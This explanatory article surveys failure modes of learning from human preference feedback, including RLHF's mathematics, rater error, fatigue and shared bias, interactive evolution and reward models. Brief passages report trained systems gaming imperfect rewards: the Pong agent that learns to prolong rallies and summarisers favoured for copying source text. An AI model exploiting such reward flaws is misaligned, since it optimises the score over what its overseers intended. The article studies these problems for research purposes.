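# Failure modes of learning from human preference feedback

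## How human choices become a training signal

Learning from human preference feedback is a way of training AI systems in which people pick the better of two or more outputs, and a program then adjusts the system to produce more outputs like those they picked. The outputs may be pictures, a robot's movements, summaries or a chatbot's replies. The unit of data is one person's choice, called a preference comparison. The person who makes it is the rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Some developers now use AI systems for part of the judging, but the methods began with people.

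Human feedback is useful because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward, and somebody has to write the rule that computes it. A video game's score provides such a rule, but household work has no equivalent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings would measure success, and a robot that maximises a rough substitute may earn a high reward even if it ruins the egg.

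Demonstration is the other obvious way to teach a machine a task, but it requires someone who can perform the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, though most people can tell a good one from a bad one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a system trained on demonstrations has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

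### Interactive evolution

In the simplest arrangement, a person's choices steer the search directly. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a formula called the fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. In interactive evolution, a person evaluates the candidates instead. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys this approach, which optimises systems "based on subjective human evaluation".

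Suppose the candidates are pictures, each drawn by the computer from its own list of numbers. The program shows twelve pictures, and the person clicks the two or three she likes. The program discards the rest and makes twelve new pictures by copying the chosen pictures' numbers with small random changes, or by mixing the numbers of one with those of another. After a few dozen rounds, the screen may show a picture that nobody could have described at the start. People have evolved music, coffee blends and likenesses of criminal suspects in much the same way.

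Each round takes some of the person's attention, which limits how many choices she can make and therefore how far she can steer. But she sees what each choice led to and can reverse it in the next round.

### From comparisons to a trained model

People cannot judge everything a system does when it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict human raters' choices and used its predictions to train the system. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. Training a system on predicted human choices is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

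The process begins with comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, a rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asking raters to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its GPT-3 language model. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt. A ranking of nine replies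 yields 36 pairs, and the training set covered 33,000 prompts.

People are asked to compare outputs rather than mark them out of ten because both Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. found that people have trouble giving consistent absolute scores. Comparing is easier, but a comparison does not record how much better the preferred output was.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each output a score that predicts which one raters would choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

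P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in scores. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt would not change any prediction.

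The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(the choice the rater made), which is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen output 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of raters they had not seen 69.6% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would.

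The last step is to optimise the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward model has to stand in for people because there are too many outputs for them to judge. Ziegler and colleagues trained their text-style policies on 2 million scored samples, using a reward model trained on as few as 5,000 human comparisons.

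Left to itself, this process drives the policy into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the new policy and π₀ the old one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree, and grows as the new one concentrates on outputs that the old one seldom gave. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near outputs like those the reward model saw in training.

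The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Take two replies that the old policy gave equally often, with a score difference of 1, so that 73% of raters would choose the first. At β = 1 the new policy gives the first reply 73% of the time when it gives either, the same split as among the raters. At β = 0.5 the share is 88%. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A small β thus turns a moderate preference into a near-certainty. Real training only approaches this solution: Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap after 2 million samples, which more training largely closed.

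Best-of-N has a similar effect without changing the policy. The system draws N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the optimisation, as lowering β does. If no two draws tie, the KL distance from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound for the general case.

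Direct preference optimisation removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the ratio of new to old probabilities. They then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the comparisons train the policy directly. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training simpler and more stable, but the labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption stay the same, so any faults in them remain.

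### Error, bias and disagreement

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B to the same question, and seven choose A. The reward model learns a score gap of log(7/3), about 0.85, which doesn't show why the raters disagreed.

Suppose seven of ten raters prefer response A to response B. The split could be random error, if everyone would prefer A on a careful reading but three people misread or clicked too fast. These mistakes are independent, so the majority will settle on A as more raters answer. The split could also come from systematic bias, if B is better but A is longer and seven raters mistook length for thoroughness. Adding a thousand more raters would then increase confidence in the wrong answer. Or the raters could genuinely disagree, with seven wanting a short answer and three wanting a detailed one. In that case nobody made a mistake, and more votes for A would not show that the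 three were wrong.

The labels are identical in every case, so the reward model cannot distinguish the cases without other evidence. If the raters were asked again, most of those who had chosen B by mistake would switch to A, while those who wanted detail would choose B again. A bias towards length would also persist, and exposing it would take an independent check of the answers. The policy is trained on the reward gap whatever its cause. At β = 0.1, from equal starting odds, A becomes nearly 4,800 times as likely as B. That is a good result if the three raters who chose B made a mistake. If length misled the seven who chose A, the system gives the worse answer almost every time, and if the raters wanted different things, the three who wanted detail hardly ever get it.

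Published agreement rates leave the same ambiguity. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' project agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, where guessing would give 25%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement, because some pairs are nearly tied and some judgements depend on taste.

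High agreement between raters does not rule out bias either, since raters can share the same bias. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying. It took 71% of its sentences on the posts and 98% on the articles whole from the source. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying. But the researchers concluded that the raters had not judged the quality they wanted, and suspected that some were favouring copied text because copying is quick to check. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters more closely and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout.

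When people compare outputs, their mistakes, the shortcuts they share, the wording of the instructions and the choice of raters all affect the training signal. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

Fitting the reward model adds further errors. Its scores are partly guesswork for kinds of output with few labels. Even if every label is right, it can also learn to reward a feature that merely accompanied the good outputs in its data. Because it gives each output a single score, it loses information about disagreement, so an answer that half the raters love and half dislike scores the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that raters' error rate approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, which underestimates human error. Christiano and colleagues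 corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice.

Optimising the policy adds no new human judgements, but it selects for behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that does so by mistake. If optimisation goes far enough, it leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

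### The 2023 catalogue

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad catalogue of these problems. It sorts them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a short fourth group for problems in training the reward model and policy together. A smaller survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, covers only reward models.

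They also classify each problem as tractable or fundamental. Better methods could address a tractable problem within RLHF. A fundamental problem is so substantial that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers have to avoid it or compensate for it with other safety measures. Four of the five reward-model problems are fundamental, compared with four of the ten feedback problems and two of the six policy problems.

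One fundamental problem is that comparisons are easy to make but carry little information. In Casper and colleagues' example, raters always recognise that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10 on 40% of occasions, but on the other 60% raters overlook its merits and take it to be worth nothing. Most comparisons then favour A, although B is worth far more on average. Richer judgements would help, but they would take more effort from each rater.

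Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between fundamental and tractable problems is not sharp, and they base each classification on a sentence or two of reasoning rather than on measurement. They classify the inability of a single reward function to represent a diverse society as fundamental, while conceding that this is a limitation of AI alignment in general. The classification also depends heavily on how narrowly one defines RLHF. A developer who fitted a separate reward model to each group of raters would avoid part of that problem and could fairly say that the method was still RLHF. Mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care only just count as tractable, because Casper and colleagues expect better working conditions and quality checks to reduce them but not eliminate them.

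## Fatigue in people who judge outputs

In preference data, fatigue is a change in a person's judgement caused by the judging itself. A rater who was careless from her first comparison is not fatigued in this sense, and a rater's tiredness does not harm the data if she still chooses as she did when fresh. Most of the research uses related measures, such as how tired people say they are or how often they agree with one another, so it supports only limited conclusions about fatigue.

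Tired raters may make more mistakes. Suppose fresh raters choose output A over output B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2, and tired raters answer at random on a fifth of their comparisons. The share choosing A falls to about 80%, and the fitted gap to 1.4. With enough raters, A still reliably scores higher because the random answers favour neither output. But adding more tired raters won't bring the gap back to 2, so the preference looks weaker than it is.

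A tired rater may also start repeating the same choice, such as always clicking on the left-hand output. If the program places outputs on the left or right at random, this habit adds random error to the pooled results. But if the newer model's output always appears on the right, each of these clicks counts against the newer model, and adding raters with the same habit makes the wrong result look more certain.

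A tired rater may judge by whatever is quickest to see. Checking a summary for accuracy means reading the source, whereas its length is obvious at a glance. Ziegler and colleagues suspected such a shortcut when their raters favoured copied text, although they did not link it to tiredness. Averaging ratings cannot remove the error if tired raters tend to use the same shortcut.

A rater's standards may also drift in one direction over a session. Comparing pairs of outputs gives some protection that scoring them out of ten does not, because a rater who has become harsher about everything is harsher about both outputs. Comparisons don't protect against a change in what she values, such as a growing impatience with long answers. Averaging across raters evens out the drift if their standards move in different directions, but not if they move the same way.

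### Fatigue in interactive evolution

Fatigue was an early problem in interactive evolution, because a person has to judge every generation of candidates. Ohsaki and Takagi (1998), in *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order*, called operators' tiredness the "biggest remaining problem" of interactive design systems. People using their program to evolve a drawing of a face needed about three hours to judge 20 generations of 20 faces, or about 27 seconds per face. Takagi's survey puts the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations, and the need to keep populations small restricts the search further.

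In simulations described in the same survey, measured fluctuations in people's ratings had little effect on the search. Takagi attributes this to the target being broad, since either of two pictures will do if a person can't tell them apart. In this setting, a tired person's random errors may matter less than her stopping.

Much of the work on reducing fatigue focused on the interface. *Method to Reduce the Human Burden of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Ohsaki, Takagi and Ingu, 1998) described three approaches: a better display of the candidates, an easier way to enter scores, and a search that needs fewer generations.

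Ohsaki and Takagi tried the display idea on their face-drawing program. The program predicted each new face's score from the scores of the previous generation, giving most weight to the faces with the most similar numbers, and showed the new faces in predicted order. They hoped a roughly sorted screen would be easier to judge. In simulation, prediction raised the correlation between the order on the screen and the true order from 0.43 to 0.56. In a test with 16 people, the correlation was 0.49 with or without prediction, and the participants found the sorted screen no easier to use.

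The simulation was an easy test because the simulated judge scored faces by the same geometric distance that the predictor used. Real people cared much more about the angle of the eyebrows and the shape of the mouth than about the nose. Ohsaki and Takagi also suspected that people's priorities change during a search, and that they start looking at the mouths once most of the faces have similar eyes. This would change their judgements mid-session even if they weren't tired, so anyone measuring fatigue has to allow for it.

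Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, had more success with sound. In each of five generations, their participants listened to a distorted spoken sentence through 20 candidate filters and rated each result on a five-step scale. Sound is especially tiring to judge because a listener has to hear the 20 clips one at a time.

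One version of the program marked the best candidate from the previous generation, so that people could compare the new ones with it. Todoroki and Takagi reasoned that after many ratings people lose their sense of what counts as good and score on a vaguer scale. Of the 12 participants who had a preference, 11 found this version easier and less tiring. Nine of the 11 with an opinion thought it also reached a good result faster. That result is not quite statistically significant, although they treat it as significant in their conclusion.

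Another version played one candidate at a time and moved on as soon as the person had rated it. All nine participants who expressed an opinion found it less tiring, and they finished sooner. But they had less chance to revise their first impressions after hearing later candidates, and Todoroki and Takagi warn that the ratings may be less reliable. They had not yet measured whether this version made the search less effective.

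People also found the work easier when the program switched to a new sentence each generation, and the quality of the final filter did not drop significantly. When every candidate came with a different sentence, the task was no easier and the final filter was worse, presumably because people could not compare the filters on the same sentence.

Neither experiment asked people to judge the same candidates early and late in a session, so the results show which interfaces people find less tiring but not how much fatigue worsened their choices. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation Using a Tabu Search Algorithm* (Takenouchi, Tokumaru and Muranaka, 2013), which changed the search itself, has the same limitation. It found that 21 participants could judge candidates more easily under its method than under a genetic algorithm, and were about equally satisfied with the results.

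An interface can also bias ratings. Yoneda, Tanaka and colleagues, in *The Effects of Button Arrangement on Evaluations in interactive Genetic Algorithms*, moved the button that takes the user to the next screen and found that candidates closer to it, whether higher or lower on the screen, tended to get better ratings. Averaging across users doesn't remove this kind of error, since everyone sees the same layout. Whether tiredness strengthens the effect is a separate question.

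Two decades after the first of these experiments, *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2018) still listed reducing fatigue as one of the field's three lines of work. By then, researchers had tried several remedies, including a learned model of the user's judgements, which is similar to a reward model.

### Signs of fatigue in annotation

Paid annotation gives a longer record of the same people at work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. All three were native speakers. They worked separately through a short training batch and seven batches of about 500 tweets, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. The software logged the time of every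 label.

Agreement fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With five labels, two annotators gave the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The decline isn't visible in the average for the whole project, which was 76 and counts as excellent by the usual convention.

The annotators' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent in two of the three annotators and weak in the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues read it as a sign that the annotators were labelling without much thought. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because randomly shuffling labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would give an average run of about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets would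 produce longer runs even from an alert annotator.

Annotators' speed was a poor guide to their agreement. The typical time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up came early, while agreement was steady. Agreement fell most steeply after the annotators had stopped getting faster. Much of the early speed-up could have come from practice.

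The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a similar level of energy and a similar reading of borderline cases. But 98 is surprisingly high given that they describe the most common dispute, between negative and neutral, as ambiguous. The software hid the annotators' labels from one another, but timestamps can't rule out that they were talking.

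Agreement fell most sharply in a batch that ran into end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the last batch took a month as the end of the semester approached. The students may have been tired or distracted because of their courses rather than the tweets, and with three annotators there is no good way to separate the two explanations. The team cites an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá in which agreement also declined from batch to batch, but the cause was not investigated.

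### Strain that raters share

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in preference comparisons (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*), partly because of what the datasets record. Those open to outside researchers contain the prompt, the outputs, the choice and often the time. They don't reliably identify the rater, and they seldom show how long she had been working, when she last took a break or what she had just been reading. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether a drift in the choices comes from tired raters, new instructions or a newer model.

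Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain may change what raters prefer. Reporting on content moderation and safety labelling describes repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts, little psychological support and pressure to keep working while distressed. The same contractors may move people between that work and preference comparisons, which can themselves be distressing when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. If many raters work under such conditions, their preferences might shift in the same direction. They guess that strained raters come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that suggest a way forward only later.

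The effect on training would start small. Suppose that unstrained raters split evenly between two replies, that a fifth of the judgements come from raters under strain, and that strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer reply. The overall share for that reply is then

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53,

and the fitted score difference rises from zero to

log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

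Strong optimisation enlarges the effect of this difference. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the warmer reply over the other by exp(0.12/β). At β = 1 the factor is 1.13, which hardly anyone would notice. At β = 0.1 it is about 3.3, so a policy that used to give the two replies equally often would now give the warmer one in 77% of the cases where it gives either.

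More raters would not remove the shift, and the way companies organise the work makes it harder to detect. People who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material are likely to err in similar ways, so each additional person adds less information than an independent rater would. With one judgement per rater, groups of n people and a correlation ρ between the judgements of people in the same group, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is

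1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9,

and the 1,000 raters count as about 48.

The correlation leaves the average shift at three points but increases the uncertainty around it. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error of an even split is 1.6 points, so a three-point shift would barely be detectable. With an effective sample of 48 raters, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the shift is too small to distinguish from noise. Agreement checks can miss a bias that raters share, and so can testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same workforce.

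All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence that strain has shifted anyone's preference labels, and they note that the correlation among RLHF raters is unmeasured. The algebra would be the same for a three-point bias from any other source, so it shows why a small shared shift deserves attention but is not evidence that strain causes one. A chatbot's warmth is also weak evidence, since its developer may have intended it. The hypothesis would gain support if an individual rater increasingly chose replies that validate the user as her exposure to distressing material grew, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. At present, only the companies that hold the records can check this.

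### Breaks, shorter sessions and repeated items

Breaks and shorter sessions are the obvious remedies, but none of these researchers tested them properly. A developer could do so without much difficulty by randomly assigning raters to sessions of, say, half an hour or two hours, and having everyone judge some of the same pairs at the end. Random assignment would deal with the exam-season problem by spreading raters with outside pressures across both groups.

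Repeated items would show what kind of change had occurred. The program would show a pair near the start of a session and again near the end, with the sides swapped. If tired raters switch from A to B about as often as from B to A, they are making more random errors. If they keep choosing the left side, they are repeating an answer. If the switches mostly favour the longer or warmer output, their judgement has drifted or they have begun to rely on a cue, and collecting more labels from tired raters won't help. People contradict themselves even when they aren't tired, so the program would also have to repeat some pairs early in the session and subtract that baseline from the total.

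Abdulmumin and colleagues similarly recommend that annotators relabel a few training items at the start of each batch. They also suggest reporting agreement for each batch and pausing when the average run of identical labels passes 1.8. They have not yet tested these proposals, and the threshold would have to change with the mix of labels. Their main recommendation is that all annotators finish a batch within a fixed window, such as 48 hours. This would bring the judgements closer together in time, but labelling a batch of 500 items in two days might tire people more.

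A better labelling tool may reduce mental effort without saving time. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, built a program that keeps the instructions on the screen, blocks invalid combinations of labels, and can show annotators an earlier item they gave the same label. Ten employees of a technology company tried both this program and a spreadsheet. They reported less mental effort with the program and took no longer. Like Todoroki and Takagi's display of the previous best candidate, the earlier item gives people a fixed point to judge against, which should slow any drift in their standards. But reports of effort from ten people, only two of whom had labelled data before, can't show that it does.

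If strain is the problem, the remedy lies more in raters' working conditions than in the rating interface. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure to distressing material may improve the data as well as the raters' lives. It is unknown how much the data would improve, if at all, but the case for decent working conditions hardly depends on that.

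## How much selection a person can do

Even a rater who never tired would have limited hours, and each of her choices would carry limited information. Together these limits set her selection capacity, which is how far her choices can steer a search. Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, and each bit halves the number of possibilities.

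### Counting the bits

Suppose a program shows 16 pictures and a person picks one. Getting from 16 possibilities to one takes four halvings, so her choice carries at most

log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Her choices over twenty rounds carry at most 80 bits of information. If the program draws each picture from ten numbers, 80 bits could set each number to one of 256 values. With a thousand numbers, there is less than a tenth of a bit for each.

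Her choice carries at most four bits, and only if she never makes a mistake and all 16 pictures were equally likely to be chosen. If one picture is obviously the best, her click adds almost no information. Other kinds of response can carry more. There are 120 ways to pick two pictures out of 16, so that choice can carry up to 6.9 bits. Marking 20 pictures on a five-point scale could in theory carry 46 bits, but people have trouble giving consistent scores.

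A comparison of two outputs carries at most one bit, and raters' errors reduce that. For its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a widely used public dataset, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its own researchers and its crowdworkers. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that everyone finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

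p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, which gives p ≈ 0.755.

If each output was equally likely to be the better one before the rater answered, her answer carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.20 bits.

At that rate, a hundred comparisons carry as much information as five error-free picks from 16 pictures.

The assumptions are doubtful. If raters share a bias, 0.2 bits is too high. If people simply want different things, there is no right answer, so p doesn't measure anything. Pairs also differ in difficulty. If 26% of them were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would still be 63%, but someone who could tell which pairs were obvious would get an average of 0.26 bits per pair. So 0.2 is only a rough figure. It rises quickly with agreement, reaching 0.36 bits under the same assumptions at the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters.

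Asking more people about the same pair helps less than asking them about new pairs. If each rater is right with probability 0.755, the majority verdict of three raters on one pair is right 85% of the time and carries 0.39 bits, whereas three raters judging three different pairs provide 0.59 bits in total. One pair can yield at most one bit, however many people judge it.

### Ten to twenty generations

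Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, introduced in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), are the best-known case of a person steering evolution by eye. Nine numbers, or genes, determine the shape of a branching stick figure. Each offspring differs from its parent by one step in one gene, so a parent has 18 possible offspring, and the user clicks on the one to breed from. Dawkins started from a dot and within a few dozen generations had figures that looked like insects, which he had not expected.

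If each of a biomorph's nine genes had 20 settings, there would be about 500 billion biomorphs, and singling one out would take 39 bits. Ten picks from 16 candidates could supply that much, since each pick carries up to four bits. But the program changes only one gene by one step per generation, so a biomorph nine steps away in every gene takes 81 generations to reach, however well the person chooses. Because she can choose only among the candidates the program offers, her choices may guide the search much less than the bit count allows.

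The usual limit is 10 or 20 generations. *Visualization of EC Landscape to Accelerate EC Conversion* (Boschetti and Takagi, 2001) adds a limit of 10 to 20 candidates per generation, so a person judges at most 400 candidates. Picking the best of 20 in each of 20 generations conveys at most about 86 bits.

The researchers tried to let the person contribute something other than ratings. Their program drew a flat map of the candidates it had already tried, and the person pointed to where the best solution might lie. They then used the method to locate buried rocks from gravity readings. It beat the unaided algorithm in all eight runs of the main test, and in seven of them it passed the algorithm's 20-generation result within 14 generations. But a formula scored the candidates in these tests. In a search guided by taste, somebody would still have to judge the candidates before the program could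 map them.

Selecting music is harder than selecting pictures because a person can't take in 16 tunes at a glance. GenJam, a program by John Biles, learns to improvise jazz solos from a listener who types "g" for good or "b" for bad as it plays. Each keystroke raises or lowers the fitness of the current measure and phrase. In *GenJam Populi* (1995), Biles and Eign call the need to hear every sample in real time a "fitness bottleneck". At a one-day technology fair, passers-by took turns as the listener and got through about 15 generations from a random start.

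Biles and Eign also tried having many people listen at once. At a concert, audience members held up the green side of a card for music they liked and the red side for music they didn't, and Biles typed "g" or "b" according to the colours he saw. Later they built button boxes that sent each listener's clicks to the program. They call it naive to assume that parallel listeners would make the feedback faster and more reliable. An audience hears no more music in an hour than one person does, so the gain is mostly in reliability, as with several raters judging the same pair. Biles and Eign also found that listeners thought the system was more complicated than it was.

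Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues described in 2008, let users build on each other's selections. Users evolved pictures on their own and published them, and others could continue from any published picture. If ten users in a chain each picked one of 16 pictures for 20 rounds, together they could supply up to 800 bits of selection, with each user making only 20 choices.

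But the ten users had no common goal, so those bits don't add up to 800 bits of progress towards what any one of them wanted. Stanley once started from someone else's alien face and ended up with a car, because the eyes had turned into wheels. A user who had set out to breed a car would have had no reason to select the alien face. Pooling people's choices in this way takes a search further from its start, but it's less useful to someone who already knows what they want.

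### Why DarwinTunes stopped improving

If human effort were the only limit on interactive evolution, a large enough crowd should remove it. DarwinTunes, an online experiment at Imperial College London, comes close to testing this. The program kept 100 eight-second loops of computer-generated sound, which listeners scored in batches of 20, from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), the program then paired the ten best loops in the batch, mixed their musical elements to make 20 new loops, and discarded the old batch.

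Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that 6,931 people gave 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. That is only about 12 ratings per person, so fatigue can hardly have mattered. Choosing ten loops out of 20 in each generation carries at most 17.5 bits, or about 44,000 bits over the whole experiment, compared with 80 bits for one person who picks one of 16 options 20 times.

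The music improved. In a separate test, listeners who didn't know how old the loops were preferred the more evolved ones. But Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off.

MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, looked for the cause with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

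change in average appeal = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄.

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is the number of offspring it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much its offspring differ from it in appeal. The first term measures selection, and is large when listeners reliably let the more appealing loops breed. The second measures transmission, and is negative when offspring are less appealing than their parents. Suppose the chosen loops are 0.3 points more appealing than the average of their generation, and their offspring are 0.3 points less appealing than their parents. Average appeal then stays the same, even though the listeners are choosing well.

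MacCallum and colleagues attribute the standstill mostly to transmission, not to the listeners. Offspring had come to resemble their parents too little, so good qualities were lost in breeding. The music still had room to improve, because the loops had not reached the researchers' estimate of the best attainable combination of clear chords and complex rhythms. Scientific American gives two likely reasons for the loss in breeding. Mixing two parents may break up elements that work well together, or pleasing music may be so delicate that small random changes spoil it. The biologist Chris Adami favours the first explanation in a commentary that the BEACON Center summarises, because chord clarity and rhythmic complexity were strongly correlated and mixing probably separated them.

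More selection would probably still have helped. The program created 50,480 loops, so each received about 1.7 ratings on average, and luck must have decided many of the choices between loops of similar appeal. More ratings per loop would have increased the first term of the equation, and appeal might have settled at a higher level. Running the experiment for another 2,000 generations with the same number of ratings per loop would change little, because that level depends on how much appeal people's selection adds in each generation compared with how much breeding destroys.

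*Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (Claidière, Kirby and Sperber, 2012) objects that DarwinTunes leaves out much of how real music develops. The program changes loops at random, whereas people change a tune in directions they find natural or pleasing. When people in experiments learned an artificial language from one another's attempts, the language came to share properties with real languages, although nobody was selecting anything. This doesn't undermine the result of MacCallum and colleagues, who were studying the listener's role in musical evolution, but it suggests that a program that made better guesses would need less selection from people.

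Biles gave GenJam musically informed ways of varying its material, such as playing a phrase backwards or transposing it, instead of changing notes at random. By 2002, he writes, GenJam had become an autonomous system which "no longer needs any explicit representation of fitness", and he concedes that it is arguably no longer evolutionary computation. Eliminating the listener's choices removed the bottleneck, but also the listener's control over what the program learns.

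### A learned stand-in for the person

The more common solution is to train a model on the person's early judgements and use it to make the later ones. A model doesn't tire, and it can judge thousands of candidates for each one the person sees.

In an early attempt with music, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained a neural network on musical ideas that people had already rated through GenJam. The approach failed, and their paper, *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, ends by discussing why. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) reported partial success with a similar program, in which networks could take over the listener's role but still fell short in many respects.

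The main difficulty, according to Pei and Takagi (2018) in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, is that a neural network needs many examples to be accurate, but a person in interactive evolution rates few candidates, on a coarse and noisy scale. In the worst case, the session ends before the model is ready. One remedy is to start with models of earlier users. The program compares their predictions with the new user's first ratings and uses the model that fits best while it trains one for the new user. Another is to fit a very simple function with a single peak to the ratings so far and put the candidate at that peak into the next generation in place of the worst one, so that a wrong guess loses only the worst candidate.

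A reward model also replaces a person with a model of her choices, but it learns from more data. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each video game, which took raters between half an hour and five hours. On the robotics tasks, the system did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On some games, training on comparisons equalled or beat training on the game's own score, but in Qbert the system never learned to finish the first level.

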